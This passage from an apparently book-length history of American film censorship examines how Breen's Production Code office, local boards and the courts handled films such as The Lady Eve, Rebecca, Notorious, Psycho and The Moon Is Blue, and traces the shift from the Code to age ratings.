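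In a letter of 9 October 1940, Breen objected mainly to five pages set on the private deck of Jean's cabin. In the first script, Charles asks if they can go down there and lights her cigarette. She tells him to kiss her. He crushes her in his arms and she sinks back on a chaise longue. The film then cuts to the ship's rail and the moonlit sea, a lighted cigarette flies over the rail into the water, and the picture fades out. This version doesn't show sex either; Sturges had already used suggestion, but Breen judged it too clear. He called the scene "a sex affair" without compensating moral values and said it had to go.

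He also explained how to fix the scene. Charles must not ask to go to the cabin, the scene could not take place on the private deck, and it would be "better to have the embrace with the couple standing up". The cigarette should go "on account of its connotations". Sturges moved the love scene to the bow of the ship, where Charles makes a speech telling Jean he has always loved her, and they embrace as the picture fades out. It fades in again the next morning on the prow cutting through the sea. Jean is getting dressed in her cabin and talking to her father, while Charles waits for her alone on deck.

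A viewer can take the fade-out to mean that they kissed for a while and went to their separate cabins, or that they spent the night together, which Breen had objected to. When Charles later learns from a photograph that Jean is a cardsharp, her response fits both interpretations. She says that she is glad he got the photograph "this morning instead of last night, if that means anything to you".

Rewriting the earlier scene changed how a later, apparently separate scene read. In the later scene, Charles asks "Will you forgive me?" and Jean mentions what happened "on the boat". Breen objected because he took these lines to refer to the sex affair, but he predicted that the same words would "probably be acceptable" once Sturges had cleaned up the earlier scene. After the change, "on the boat" could mean Jean's cheating or Charles's priggishness. A list of forbidden phrases couldn't have solved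 this problem, because the same words were objectionable in one draft and fine in the next.

Sturges may have written the cabin scene intending to give it up, as writers often did with material they hoped to trade. Bernstein thinks he "must have written" these pages knowing what would happen and gave them up quickly to earn goodwill. No letter proves it, and Sturges had another reason to revise. In the first script, Charles has already seen the photograph when he goes to Jean's cabin, so he sleeps with a woman he knows to be a crook and then rejects her for it. Moving the discovery to the next morning made him merely a prig. Perhaps Sturges conceded something he was glad to change anyway.

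Sturges got a lot in return. Breen wrote the word "in" beside several of his demands for cuts, apparently to record that he had given way. One line he let stay was Jean's remark to Charles on their first evening, "Don't you think we ought to go to bed?" Breen accepted it on the understanding that she would say it "without any suggestive inference, or reaction". In the film, Stanwyck looks straight ahead, stubs out a cigarette and sounds almost like a parent. Later, a fellow crook invents a story about Jean's family in which her mother takes up with an earl's groom. Breen insisted on a line establishing that the mother had divorced the earl first, but he let Sturges keep a joke implying that the groom had already fathered a daughter during the marriage.

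Sturges also used a tactic that Bernstein calls overkill. He packed his scripts with so many possible violations that an examiner who challenged every one would have had no film left. It helped that he was charming, that the PCA probably admired him, and that his rivals were also testing the limits in 1940. Breen's exhaustion helped too, and Breen resigned for a time in the spring of 1941.

Sturges's later film *The Miracle of Morgan's Creek* (1944) took the method further. Its heroine becomes pregnant after a party for soldiers and can't remember whom she married. According to TCM's *The Big Idea Behind THE MIRACLE OF MORGAN'S CREEK*, Breen often sent back a page or two of notes on a script, but he sent seven single-spaced pages on the first 116 pages of this one, and the studio asked for a meeting. Sturges also delivered the script in installments. *On Deadline and Reviewed in Pieces* (2017),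 a study of the production records, argues that this led to a looser review, plausibly because it is hard to judge what a whole film conveys from only part of its script.

### What the local boards cut

*The Lady Eve* received its seal on 26 December 1940 and opened the following March. Several local censors judged the same finished film, so their decisions can be compared. Chicago, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia passed it without cuts, while Kansas, Maryland, Ohio, Pennsylvania and San Antonio cut it.

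Some of the cuts were to material Breen had flagged. Ohio, among others, objected to the joke about the groom. But most were to material he had not mentioned. In one scene Charles and Jean, now married and on a train, discuss an earlier elopement of hers, and she says that she and the man made up different names at the inns where they stayed. Ohio cut it. Breen had commented only on her nightgown and on keeping her away from the bed. Bernstein argues that Breen was so focused on where Jean sat that he missed what she said.

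Two scenes in Jean's stateroom troubled the boards most, and Breen had objected to neither in his letters. In one, Charles kneels to put a shoe on her foot. In the other, Jean holds him close beside a chaise longue, runs her fingers through his hair and breathes in his face, mostly in a single shot lasting more than three minutes, though they never kiss. Breen had removed a private deck, a reclining embrace and a cigarette, but the film still had a chaise longue in Jean's cabin and a scene at least as erotic as the one he removed. All four states wanted cuts in these scenes. Pennsylvania removed Jean's sigh as she imagines meeting her future husband, and the moment when Charles pulls down her skirt to cover her legs. Ohio at first wanted the whole scene out, but the industry's representatives persuaded it to cut only the last few lines, while Pennsylvania refused to compromise.

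It is hard to tell from a script how suggestive such a scene will be, because that depends on how close the actors are and how long the camera stays on them. The boards saw only the finished film, and its director had not spent weeks winning them over. But the PCA also had to approve the finished film, so Breen's office could have objected but didn't.

The boards could also judge a scene's meaning correctly but cut the wrong part. In the shoe scene, a twenty-second shot shows Charles looking slowly up Jean's leg to her face and then pausing at her neckline. Nobody asked for this shot to be removed. The four states instead cut some closer shots that follow, in which Charles is dizzy from her perfume and Jean looks blurred to him. Pennsylvania described these as a view where "he allows his eyes to pass up and down over her", which he doesn't do in them. Bernstein suspects that the censors had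 merged the shots in their memory.

San Antonio's inspector justified her cuts with the industry's own rules. She told Breen that the two scenes broke the Code's ban on "suggestive postures and gestures" and used seduction for comedy. She had a strong case on the Code's wording alone.

Kansas cut *The Lady Eve* heavily, then became one of only two boards, with New York, to pass Sturges's next romantic comedy, *The Palm Beach Story* (1942), uncut, so the split does not show that some places were simply strict and others lenient. Each board worked under its own law. The Kansas State Historical Society's *Board of Review* describes a panel of three people who could remove anything "cruel, obscene, indecent or immoral", or likely to "debase and corrupt morals". With wording that broad, decisions must have depended a good deal on who the three members were. A producer couldn't have predicted from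 the law what a board would accept.

### Outwitted or in agreement

Admirers of Sturges like to think he fooled the censor. The critic James Agee joked in his review of *The Miracle of Morgan's Creek* that somebody must have hypnotized the Hays Office, or worse. The stateroom scenes and the false names at the inns give this view some support. So does Ellen's remark in *My Favorite Wife*, after the call about the annulment, that "the road is open", a double meaning Glitre thinks the PCA missed.

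Breen plainly understood the cabin scene. He had read a flying cigarette as a sign of sex, so he almost certainly saw what a fade-out on an embrace might mean, and he had suggested the standing embrace himself. In *My Favorite Wife*, the PCA proposed the mad-husband explanation, and Breen traded jokes with the director about the subject they had agreed not to show. Agreement explains the main compromises in both films better than trickery does. The PCA more likely overlooked many of the smaller things that the boards later cut. Sturges seems to have used the agreement to get more past a tired Breen than it allowed.

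Whether the arrangement protected innocent viewers is much less certain. The boards' cuts can't settle the question, because professional censors were much more likely than innocent viewers to notice a hint. A child in Ohio could have missed one that an examiner there caught.

Complaints from the public are a bigger problem for Joy's theory. In 1933 a bedroom scene in the family comedy *State Fair*, which only suggested a sexual encounter, drew more protests than any film had since 1930. Fathers who had taken their wives and children resented the surprise. After *The Miracle of Morgan's Creek*, in which the heroine gives birth to sextuplets, a viewer in Minneapolis wrote to complain, "My boy thought she must have passed the night with 6 soldiers or sailors." The boy was wrong about the biology, but he had inferred sex from the film. People who missed the hints had no reason to write in, so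 we can't tell from such letters how many children understood them. But the letters do show that viewers did not divide neatly into sophisticated adults and innocent children. Because the film had never stated what the boy inferred, the studio could still deny it, whether or not that deniability protected him.

Outsiders had not agreed to the bargain and were not bound by it. The Legion of Decency gave *My Favorite Wife* a "B" (partly objectionable), and more than half of its "B" ratings in 1940 went to films it accused of treating marriage or divorce lightly. It then condemned MGM's *Two-Faced Woman* outright. To get a milder rating, MGM re-edited the film and announced that the industry had authorized the PCA to turn down any future screenplay "dealing with marital intimacies". The companies had banned gangster films in the same way ten years earlier. The new ban had gaps, as the old one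 had. *The Palm Beach Story*, in which a wife leaves her husband to find a richer one and he follows her, opened in late 1942 with a seal.

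## Props, timing and cutting: Hitchcock from Rebecca to Psycho

Kanin and Sturges hinted mostly through dialogue and acting. Alfred Hitchcock, an English director who had worked under British censors before he made his first American film in 1940, relied more on things that hardly show in a script, such as what a room contains, how long a shot lasts and what comes after it. In *Alfred Hitchcock and the Censors*, Leff (1999) argues that Hitchcock and Breen usually got on because both preferred suggestion to display.

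Hitchcock also loved telling stories about censors and used them to publicize his films. He claimed, for example, that the chief British censor had one opaque spectacle lens, and that whenever a doubtful scene came up, he would speak to the censor, who would turn his head and miss it. Several famous stories about his American films come from him or his colleagues, so it helps to compare them with what the censors wrote at the time.

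According to John Billheimer's *Hitchcock and the Censors* (2019), censors demanded an average of 22.5 changes to each of Hitchcock's American films. This figure counts demands, so it doesn't show how many Hitchcock met, and it gives a trivial change the same weight as a new ending. On *Notorious*, for example, the Production Code Administration wanted the story to make up for the heroine's immorality, and it also told Hitchcock to avoid "derogatory references to Brazilian food".

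### Rebecca: a doctor's office and a nightgown

In *Rebecca* (1940), a shy young woman (Joan Fontaine) marries a rich widower, Maxim de Winter (Laurence Olivier), and finds that the memory of his first wife, Rebecca, still dominates the house. The housekeeper, Mrs. Danvers (Judith Anderson), was devoted to Rebecca and resents the new wife. In Daphne du Maurier's novel, Maxim murdered Rebecca and gets away with it.

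Breen wrote to the producer, David O. Selznick, on 5 September 1939 that the script broke the Code in three ways: the murderer went free, there were "quite inescapable inferences of sex perversion", and the dialogue kept mentioning Rebecca's affair with her cousin Favell and the child she was supposed to be expecting. Berenstein (1998) quotes the letter in *Adaptation, Censorship, and Audiences of Questionable Type* and argues that "sex perversion" must have meant lesbianism here, since Breen dealt with the affair separately.

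The studio met the first objection by changing how Rebecca dies. In the film, according to TCM's synopsis, Maxim strikes her and she dies when her head hits a piece of ship's tackle. Selznick complained that he now had a story about "a man who buried a wife who was killed accidentally".

The censors also worried that a doctor Rebecca had secretly visited in London was an abortionist. Hitchcock assured Breen that the character would be a doctor and nothing more, and in the film he reveals only that Rebecca had cancer. But as Leff points out, Hitchcock put the office in a dingy part of London and gave the doctor no nurse or other staff. A viewer might well wonder why a rich woman who thought she was pregnant would go to such a place. Breen could check the doctor's lines in the script, but an empty office wouldn't have stood out there.

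*Censorship of Alfred Hitchcock's 1940 Movie* (2015) quotes a follow-up letter in which Breen insisted on "no suggestion whatever of a perverted relationship" between Mrs. Danvers and Rebecca. He objected to Danvers describing Rebecca's body and to her "handling of the various garments, particularly the night gown". The Code's ban on any inference of homosexuality was a rule about meaning, and Breen had identified in advance which details of the scene would convey that meaning. Hitchcock made promises and then filmed the scene anyway. Danvers shows the new wife round Rebecca's bedroom and handles the lingerie and the sheer nightgown as if Rebecca were still wearing them.

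The studio did remove a line in which Danvers told Favell that Rebecca "despised all men", the words that came closest to stating the forbidden idea, but the film kept the gestures that suggested it. Breen had understood the suggestion months before the film came out, although Criterion's *Rebecca*, an essay on the film, finds the lingerie scene so erotic that it seems "as if the censors couldn't grasp it". It isn't clear why the PCA gave the film a seal anyway. Perhaps the office decided that, with the line gone, a viewer could take Danvers's behavior for grief.

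It is also hard to know what audiences made of it. Geoffrey Shurlock, Breen's deputy and later his successor, wrote in an official review of the finished film that Rebecca's spirit survived in every corner of the estate. Variety found the film "fraught with all manner of hidden meaning" but didn't say what it was. Both had clearly noticed Rebecca's hold over the house, but a reviewer in 1940 who also saw sexual desire in it might not have felt able to print that.

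### Notorious and the three-second rule

In *Notorious* (1946), Cary Grant plays an American agent who recruits the daughter of a convicted Nazi spy, played by Ingrid Bergman, to seduce a Nazi in Brazil. The agent and his recruit fall in love. In the film's best-known scene, the camera stays close to their faces as they move from a balcony through a Rio apartment to the door. They kiss, murmur about dinner, kiss again, and go on kissing while he makes a telephone call. The scene lasts about two and a half minutes, but no single kiss lasts long.

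The Code banned "excessive and lustful kissing" but set no time limit. The usual explanation is that Hollywood had a rule against kisses of more than three seconds, and Far Out's *How did Alfred Hitchcock get the longest kiss in movie history* wrongly calls this limit one of the Code's own stipulations.

The best evidence for a time limit on kisses is Bergman's recollection, quoted in Futility Closet's *Decorum*, that the censors had to leave the scene alone because "we never at any one point kissed for more than three seconds". *Decorum* therefore treats three seconds as the practical rule, though it also quotes the Code's vaguer wording. Bergman was there, so her account is good evidence that she and Hitchcock broke up the kiss with the censors in mind. But she was speaking years later and didn't work for the PCA, and may have picked up the number from the legend of the three-second rule.

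Other accounts of the three-second rule differ. *Censorship?*, a Los Angeles Times article about a book of letters mostly by Breen, gives the limit as 30 seconds. *The Strangest Rule of the Hollywood Golden Age Involved Kissing* calls the three-second rule a myth and says that nobody timed displays of affection.

The censors' written comments suggest that they cared about how long a kiss lasted but had no fixed limit. Leff quotes them objecting to "lustful and prolonged kissing", and says that Breen passed the scene because it contained many kisses instead of one prolonged one. None of the letters Leff quotes on *Notorious* gives a time limit. A reviewer may still have suggested one in conversation, but Breen's letters could be very specific about beds, cigarettes and whether a couple was standing up, and a three-second limit would have been easy to write down. The most likely explanation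 is that the PCA judged whether a kiss went on too long, and that filmmakers or later writers turned this judgment into a number.

Breen applied the words "excessive and lustful" to the kissing scene in *Notorious*, which left him free to object to the whole sequence. He passed it anyway, either because he judged each kiss separately or because he trusted Hitchcock. Leff thinks the censors did trust Hitchcock to tame his most controversial material. Their main concern with this film had been the heroine's sexual past, and Hitchcock had already cut enough references to it to satisfy them. People often tell the story to show how easily a clever person can get round a rigid rule, but the scene would show that only if Breen had been enforcing a three-second limit. Such a limit would be under-inclusive, because it would allow a hundred two-second kisses in a row, which would defeat its purpose.

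### North by Northwest: a train and a tunnel

At the end of *North by Northwest* (1959), Cary Grant pulls Eva Marie Saint up into his berth on a sleeper train, and they fall back kissing. The version Hitchcock first showed the PCA ended there. The office told him the couple had to be sitting up at the fade-out, or at least not lying down. According to Leff, Hitchcock remembered some unused footage of the train rushing into a tunnel. He ended the film by cutting to it just as the couple start to fall back.

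The demand concerned one element, the position of two bodies, and the new ending met it because the audience never sees the couple lie down. But the new ending also made the sexual meaning more obvious. A couple who fall back on a bunk may only be kissing, but it is hard to think of a non-sexual reason to follow them with a train entering a tunnel, so the meaning is barely deniable. In 1940 Breen had made Sturges remove a flying cigarette from *The Lady Eve* because of its connotations, and the tunnel's connotations are at least as strong.

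Leff says that the censors were pleased with the change, and they may well have got the joke. By then the more liberal Shurlock had replaced Breen. The two men had differed in the same way over *Rear Window* (1954), in which a man with a broken leg spies on his neighbors. The script had a young woman appear in black panties and no top. Breen wrote that she should wear "at least a full slip" and complained that the shot gave the section "the flavor of a peep show". Hitchcock went ahead, probably expecting Shurlock to be in charge by the time of the final review. In the finished film the woman's bra falls off while her back is to the camera, so the audience doesn't see her breasts, and Shurlock approved the shot. It complied with the ban on nudity but kept the peep-show flavor, which suited a film about spying on people.

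### Psycho: what seventy shots can suggest

In *Psycho* (1960), Marion Crane (Janet Leigh) steals $40,000, stops at a lonely motel run by Norman Bates (Anthony Perkins), and is stabbed to death in the shower less than halfway through the film. The PCA read the script in November 1959 and accepted the basic story, but said it could not give the film a seal unless the studio changed lines that pointed to incest between Norman and his mother. It also advised caution about showing a toilet. Shurlock asked for "the utmost care" with shots of Marion's naked body, but Leff says the murder itself didn't concern him. Shurlock had only read the scene, and most of its force came from the filming and cutting.

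The murder lasts about forty-five seconds and contains over seventy shots, so the average shot lasts less than two-thirds of a second. Each one shows a fragment, such as a raised knife, part of a body or a screaming face. Viewers have no time to inspect each shot before the next appears, and they naturally connect them. If a knife comes down in one shot and the next shows bare skin, the knife seems to have hit the skin. The sounds of stabbing and Bernard Herrmann's shrieking violins strengthen this impression. By Leff's account, only one shot shows the knife touching Marion. It lasts less than a second, and the blade dents her skin without going in.

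Audiences swore they had seen more than this. Some even believed the film had switched from black and white to color and shown red blood pouring from deep wounds, according to TCM's *Psycho*. The blood was chocolate syrup, and Hitchcock later said he had avoided color because it would have made the scene too gory. Stories about audience reactions tend to be exaggerated in retelling, but anyone who did remember red must have imagined it.

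Whether the scene shows nudity is harder to settle, because the people involved disagree about whose body is on screen. Leigh wrote that she wore patches of flesh-colored moleskin and that every shot in the scene was of her. The production also employed a model, Marli Renfro, as her double. María del Carmen Garrido Hornos writes in a chapter of *Peeping Through the Holes* (Olivares Merino and Olivares Merino, 2013) that Hitchcock hired Renfro for shots that needed to show Marion's chest. Renfro worked nude on the set, according to TCM, but Dollar writes on History.com that she wore patches too. If Leigh was right, viewers who thought they saw her naked were mostly reacting to the cutting, but if some shots are of an uncovered Renfro, a few of those viewers may have seen actual nudity.

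### The five reviewers

Leff tells the best-known story about what the PCA saw. When five of its reviewers watched the finished film, three were sure they had glimpsed Marion naked during the murder and two disagreed. Shurlock told Hitchcock to take out the nudity. Two days later Hitchcock sent back the print unchanged. This time three reviewers saw no nudity and two saw it.

Leff takes this from Stephen Rebello's *Alfred Hitchcock and the Making of Psycho*, published in 1990, thirty years after the screenings. One reviewer changing sides would be enough to explain the numbers, but Leff says the reviewers "exchanged positions", so all five must have changed. Garrido Hornos also says all five changed their minds, but her account of the film's censorship cites both Leff and Rebello, so it doesn't independently confirm theirs.

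The American Film Institute's catalog, in a note reprinted by TCM, quotes a PCA memo from the time that fits the story badly. The office viewed the film on 19 February 1960 and refused to approve it. In the memo, it objected to the passionate opening scene between Marion and her lover, a suggestive line, and Norman watching Marion take off her bra. It described the nude shots in the shower scene as "some impressionistic, some completely realistic" and said that all of them broke the Code's ban on nudity "in fact or in silhouette". The quoted passages don't mention a split among the reviewers. The PCA issued the seal on 3 March, "based upon the revised scenes as reviewed in our projection room" the day before. According to the catalog, the studio had apparently made the cuts.

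Both accounts could be partly true. Hitchcock did give up an overhead shot of Marion's body slumped over the bath, which showed her buttocks, so the film the PCA finally passed can't have been wholly unchanged. He may also have revised other scenes while leaving the rapid cutting alone.

Other accounts make the history even less clear. In 1961 the New York Times reported that Shurlock had forced Hitchcock to reshoot the whole shower scene to make it less sexy. Later writers say that Hitchcock offered to refilm a scene if somebody from the PCA came to the set, and that nobody came, but they disagree about whether it was the murder or the opening scene. The assistant director, Hilton Green, recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Psycho’ takes a stab at history with 50th anniversary screening* (2010) that the censors' real problem was the toilet. This fits the PCA's advice on the script but not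 the objections in the February memo.

The claim that the print was unchanged also makes Hitchcock look clever, while the claim that he was forced to reshoot makes Shurlock look strict when people were criticizing him for passing the film. The memo deserves the most weight because the office wrote it for its own use within days of seeing the film. It shows that the PCA believed it had seen real nudity and gave the film a seal only after reviewing revised scenes. The story of the five reviewers is plausible but relies on recollection.

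### Other censors, same scene

Disagreement between institutions is much better documented. The British Board received the film in June 1960. According to the BBFC's *Psycho (1960)*, its examiners told the distributor to "drastically reduce shots and sounds of girl being stabbed in shower", and to remove "all shots of her breasts or navel". The distributor complied, and the Board gave the film an X certificate, which kept out anyone under 16. The sounds were part of the illusion, and the examiners would have missed them if they had checked only the pictures. When viewers wrote in to demand a ban, the Board replied that the film was unpleasant, but not enough to refuse. It passed the film uncut on video in 1986 for viewers aged 15 and over.

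The Legion of Decency asked for three cuts to *Psycho*, none of them in the shower scene. It wanted to remove the shots of Marion taking off her bra, shorten the shots of Norman washing blood off his hands, and reduce the number of times a detective is stabbed from four to two. So at least one group of censors did ask for a numerical limit, though on stabbings rather than the length of a kiss. Even with the cuts, the Legion called the film objectionable in part for everybody and complained that its sex and violence had no dramatic justification.

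These comparisons aren't exact, since prints may have differed between countries, and Hitchcock's papers suggest that a foreign version had extra footage in the opening scene. But in its memo, the PCA objected to the nudity in the murder scene but not the stabbing, while the British objected to both and the Legion did not object to the scene.

Nobody could have told whether *Psycho* did any harm by examining the print. Henry Adolph Busch, who went on trial in Los Angeles in December 1960 for killing three women, said that the film had prompted the third murder. Hitchcock replied that he would like to know what film Busch had seen before the second. His reply was glib, but a murderer's excuse is weak evidence about the effect of a film that millions of people had watched.

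### Judging an impression

*Psycho* shows that even a rule as simple as a ban on nudity is only easy to apply consistently if examiners watch the film in the right way. A reviewer who stops the film and studies each frame can usually tell whether it shows a naked body, but one who watches at normal speed learns only whether the scene gives that impression. People can honestly disagree about an impression that lasts half a second, and one person may get a different impression the second time. If the story of the five reviewers is true, they were asked about an element, nudity, but reported an impression, so it is not surprising that their answers changed.

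Hitchcock argued that the scene showed no nakedness and that the knife never pierced Marion's skin. He was asking the censors to judge only the scene's elements. This was a weak defense because the Code's drafters were worried about what films did to audiences, not about whether actresses undressed. The memo condemned the "impressionistic" shots along with the realistic ones, by the same reasoning that led the drafters to ban silhouettes. On the Code's own terms, an illusion of nudity that convinced three censors was a problem even if Leigh was covered in moleskin.

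Judging meaning would not have solved every problem, however. Hitchcock got some material past the censors even when they had the power to object to what it conveyed. Breen understood exactly what the nightgown in *Rebecca* suggested, and it stayed in the film. The wording on kisses was loose enough to cover the whole scene in *Notorious*, but he passed it.

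## From refusal to ratings: The Moon Is Blue, the courts and the American rating rules

The Production Code Administration (PCA) seal covered a film but not the posters outside the cinema, and Howard Hughes took advantage of this with his Western *The Outlaw*. The PCA gave the film a seal on condition that he made certain cuts, according to Motion Picture Herald's *This Week in the News* (1944). Much of the publicity for its San Francisco opening in February 1943 used pin-up pictures of its star, Jane Russell. TCM describes billboards with the line "What are the two reasons for Jane Russell's rise to stardom?" The Herald's reviewer reported that the sex scenes shocked the audience, but that people also laughed in the wrong places and were weary by the end.

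Hughes reissued the film in 1946 with advertisements that the industry's association had not approved, and the association threatened to revoke the seal. He sued, lost, and agreed to make the cuts. An examiner who studied only the print could hardly have predicted a dispute over advertising. Today the American ratings office, the Classification and Rating Administration, must also approve every trailer, poster and social media advertisement for a film it rates, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

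### A comedy with little to cut

Otto Preminger's *The Moon Is Blue* (1953) gave Breen a different problem, because there was almost nothing on the screen to remove. Two bachelors, played by William Holden and David Niven, try to seduce Patty O'Neill (Maggie McNamara), who discusses seduction frankly with both and turns them down. She asks one, "Would you try to seduce me?" BAMPFA, the Berkeley film archive, notes that "barely a prim kiss is exchanged".

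Preminger decided early to make the film a test case, according to TCM's *The Moon Is Blue*. He wouldn't submit the script, but a copy reached Breen. Breen objected to the subject itself and wanted the film to condemn the Niven character's womanizing. Preminger agreed to that but otherwise made the film his own way. Breen refused it a seal, and Preminger's appeal failed.

Breen relied on the Code's clause against suggesting that "low forms of sex relationships are accepted as common things". He thought the film broke it when a character mocks Patty as a "professional virgin" and tells her that people who advertise usually have something to sell. *Eeek! A Virgin!*, from Today in Civil Liberties History, quotes his office's complaint about "an unacceptably light attitude towards seduction, illicit sex, chastity, and virginity".

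The PCA probably did not refuse the film because of its naughty words, although AllMovie's *The Moon Is Blue* gives that explanation. "Virgin" and "seduce" were not on the long list of banned expressions that the association adopted in 1939, and Breen would have had no reason to demand a condemnation of womanizing if deleting a few words would have satisfied him. *Censorship and Self-Regulation* also says that he refused to confine himself to the Code's written provisions.

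Breen's usual remedies didn't fit *The Moon Is Blue*. He could ask Sturges to stage an embrace standing up or remove a cigarette, and he could ask that an adulteress be punished or show remorse. But Patty commits no sin, and the film ends with her engaged to be married, so the story already met the formula of compensating moral values better than most. *You Can't Censor a Look*, a chapter in a book of the period, calls the film "extremely moral" and says that the Breen Office did not consider a girl's virginity a proper subject for comedy.

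Breen did have a case under the Code's General Principles, which covered moral standards as well as conduct. A film can leave its heroine chaste and still make chastity look slightly ridiculous. Whether The Moon Is Blue does so depends on whether the audience laughs at Patty or at the men she outwits, and viewers might well differ.

United Artists released the film without a seal, first in a few cities and then nationwide, and it made a lot of money. This would have been much harder in 1935. The big studios had owned many of the best cinemas, but an antitrust ruling in 1948 forced them to give these up, and the new owners had less reason to insist on the seal. Showing the film still carried some risk. Maryland's censors banned it, and a judge in Jersey City fined Alfred Manfredonia, who managed the Stanley Theatre, $100 for showing it.

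Kansas also banned *The Moon Is Blue*, under the same broadly worded law its board had used to cut *The Lady Eve*. The film's producer, Holmby Productions, took the case to the US Supreme Court and won in 1955. The Court issued only a brief order, but its later opinion in *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1968) lists the Kansas wording among the standards it had found unconstitutionally vague.

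### What the Supreme Court required

The First Amendment restrains governments, not trade associations, so none of the Court's film rulings bound Breen. But the studios had accepted the Code largely to fend off government censorship, and they needed it less as the courts weakened the censors.

Until 1952, the Constitution hardly restricted film censors. In 1915 the Supreme Court had called film exhibition "a business pure and simple" and refused to treat it as part of the press. It abandoned that view in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), a case about *The Miracle*, an Italian film in which a peasant woman believes that the stranger who made her pregnant was Saint Joseph. New York's examiners had licensed the film. During its run of about eight weeks, the Regents, who headed the state's education department, received hundreds of letters and telegrams for and against it. They watched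 the film, declared it "sacrilegious" and had the license withdrawn.

The Court held that films are protected speech and that a state may not ban one because a censor finds it sacrilegious. New York's judges had defined "sacrilegious" as treating any religion with "contempt, mockery, scorn and ridicule". The Court replied that this definition left the censor "adrift upon a boundless sea" of conflicting beliefs, and that he would end up following the loudest and most powerful churches. It also held that a state has no legitimate interest in protecting religions from views they dislike, an objection that better drafting could not fix. The Court left open whether a state could censor obscene films under a clearly drawn law.

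Over the next three years, the Court struck down several other standards, including Ohio's requirement that films be "moral, educational or amusing and harmless". The Code's first General Principle, that no picture may lower the moral standards of those who see it, would almost certainly have failed too if a state had tried to enforce it.

In 1954 New York's legislature tried to be more precise by defining an immoral film as, among other things, one that presents acts of sexual immorality as "desirable, acceptable or proper patterns of behavior". The state's examiners applied the definition to a French film of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and demanded cuts to three scenes. When the distributor appealed, the Regents objected to the film's whole theme, because it presented adultery as acceptable. New York's highest court agreed, though it said the film was not obscene.

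Chief Judge Conway of that court argued that a censor had to be able to look past the elements of a film because the law "is concerned with effect". He warned that if states could ban only obscenity, filmmakers would corrupt the public by methods that "craft will insure do not fall squarely within the definition". His prediction about filmmakers was quite sound, and Joy and Breen had learned the same thing from experience.

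The Court nevertheless ruled against New York in *Kingsley International Pictures Corp. v. Regents* (1959). It accepted the state's reading of the film, but held that New York had banned it for advocating an idea, that adultery is sometimes right, which the First Amendment protects "no less than advocacy of socialism or the single tax". Nobody had suggested that the film would incite anyone to break the law. After the ruling, a state could not ban a film over the kind of complaint that Gerard Donnelly had made about the "thesis" of *Back Street* in 1932.

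The Court did not call the New York law vague, and Justice Frankfurter, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, described it as the work of careful lawyers. So a government may have no right to apply a standard even when it is reasonably definite. Justice Black, who had not seen the film, added that the justices were about the worst possible board of censors. He pointed out that New York had banned the film for making adultery too alluring, while D. H. Lawrence, who wrote the novel behind the film, wanted to censor only work that made sex ugly.

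In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court reversed the conviction of Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore and had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have licensed the film. The Court objected to the licensing procedure, under which an exhibitor whose film was refused had to go to court and prove the board wrong, with no guarantee of a quick answer. It put the burden of proof on the censor, who had to license the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and it required a prompt decision from the judge. Part of the Court's reasoning was that a censor, whose job is to censor, may give less weight to free expression than a judge would, and that an exhibitor facing a long and costly case may just drop the film.

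### Viva Maria in Dallas

Dallas classified films by age rather than banning them. Under its 1965 ordinance, a board of nine unpaid members judged films suitable or unsuitable for people under 16, and adults could see either kind. The standard was a detailed outcome judgment. A film was unsuitable if it portrayed crime or sexual promiscuity in a way likely to encourage them among the young. The board had to consider whether the film would give young people the impression that such conduct was "profitable, desirable, acceptable, respectable, praiseworthy or commonly accepted". It also had to consider the film as a whole and weigh the harm against any artistic or educational value.

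Five members of the board watched *Viva Maria*, a comic adventure film, and eight voted to classify it as unsuitable, without giving reasons. Two members later testified that several scenes showed men and women behaving in unacceptable ways, but both conceded that the promiscuity was only implied. They also acknowledged that some farcical violence involving clergymen might have influenced the board, although the ordinance did not mention sacrilege. The trial judge upheld the decision because "two or three features" of the film looked unsuitable to him, and he told the lawyers who asked for findings that he was too busy.

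The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down by 8 to 1. The city had not defined "sexual promiscuity", which might cover anything from an orgy to any sex outside marriage, and the six adjectives left each board member to decide what a film was praising. The Court also worried that producers who couldn't tell what Dallas wanted might "choose nothing but the innocuous" without ever appearing before the board, especially since other cities were copying the ordinance. Review by a judge could not fix this, because the judge would have to apply the same vague words.

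Dallas replied that it was only classifying films, to protect children. The Court held that neither fact excused vagueness, but it did not rule out protecting children by law. On the same day, in *Ginsberg v. New York*, it upheld a ban on selling certain sexual material to minors, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. Dallas (1968)* points out. Unlike Dallas, New York had defined its standard, "harmful to minors," narrowly, using the Court's own tests for obscenity. A legislature could therefore still ask officials to judge a work as a whole, as long as it told them what to look for.

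This is stricter than any standard the PCA had to meet. Breen generally gave reasons, and gave them early enough for a studio to act on them, so his office was in some ways better run than the Dallas board. But a filmmaker who thought his reasons were bad could appeal only to the companies that employed Breen.

### The Code gives way

The association revised the Code three times after *The Moon Is Blue*. In 1955 Preminger released *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict, also without a seal, and it did well too. In 1956 the association let films deal with drug addiction and prostitution, within limits, and dropped the ban on interracial relationships. In 1961 it allowed films to refer to homosexuality with "care, discretion and restraint". It gave *The Moon Is Blue* a seal the same year, though the film had not changed.

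The first two revisions mostly changed items on the list. In 1966 the association, now under Jack Valenti, replaced the list with about a dozen brief standards. For example, films were to respect "the basic dignity and value of human life" and not to justify illicit sex. Many of the standards were outcome judgments, and several were as loose as the wording the Supreme Court had been striking down. The association also began to label some films "Suggested for Mature Audiences". This change was more important because it gave the office an option besides approving or rejecting a film.

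Ratings replaced the Code on 1 November 1968, about six months after the Dallas and *Ginsberg* decisions. Valenti later cited the Court's April rulings as one of his reasons, because they made clear that states and cities could restrict what children saw if they drafted their laws well. The four original ratings were G for everybody, M for mature audiences, R for films that children could see only with an adult, and X for films they could not see at all. M eventually became PG. The association added PG-13 in 1984 and replaced X with NC-17 in 1990.

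While the companies sold tickets for every film to people of all ages, any decision about what a ten-year-old could watch also applied to a forty-year-old. Ratings separated the two audiences, so a mistake by the raters kept a film from part of its audience instead of all of it.

Under the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), raters watch the completed film and choose the rating that they think most American parents would choose. They do not decide what films may contain or assess a film's quality or social value. Their rating is still a judgment about a whole work, but somebody could check it by asking parents, whereas nobody had a comparable way to check whether a film lowered moral standards.

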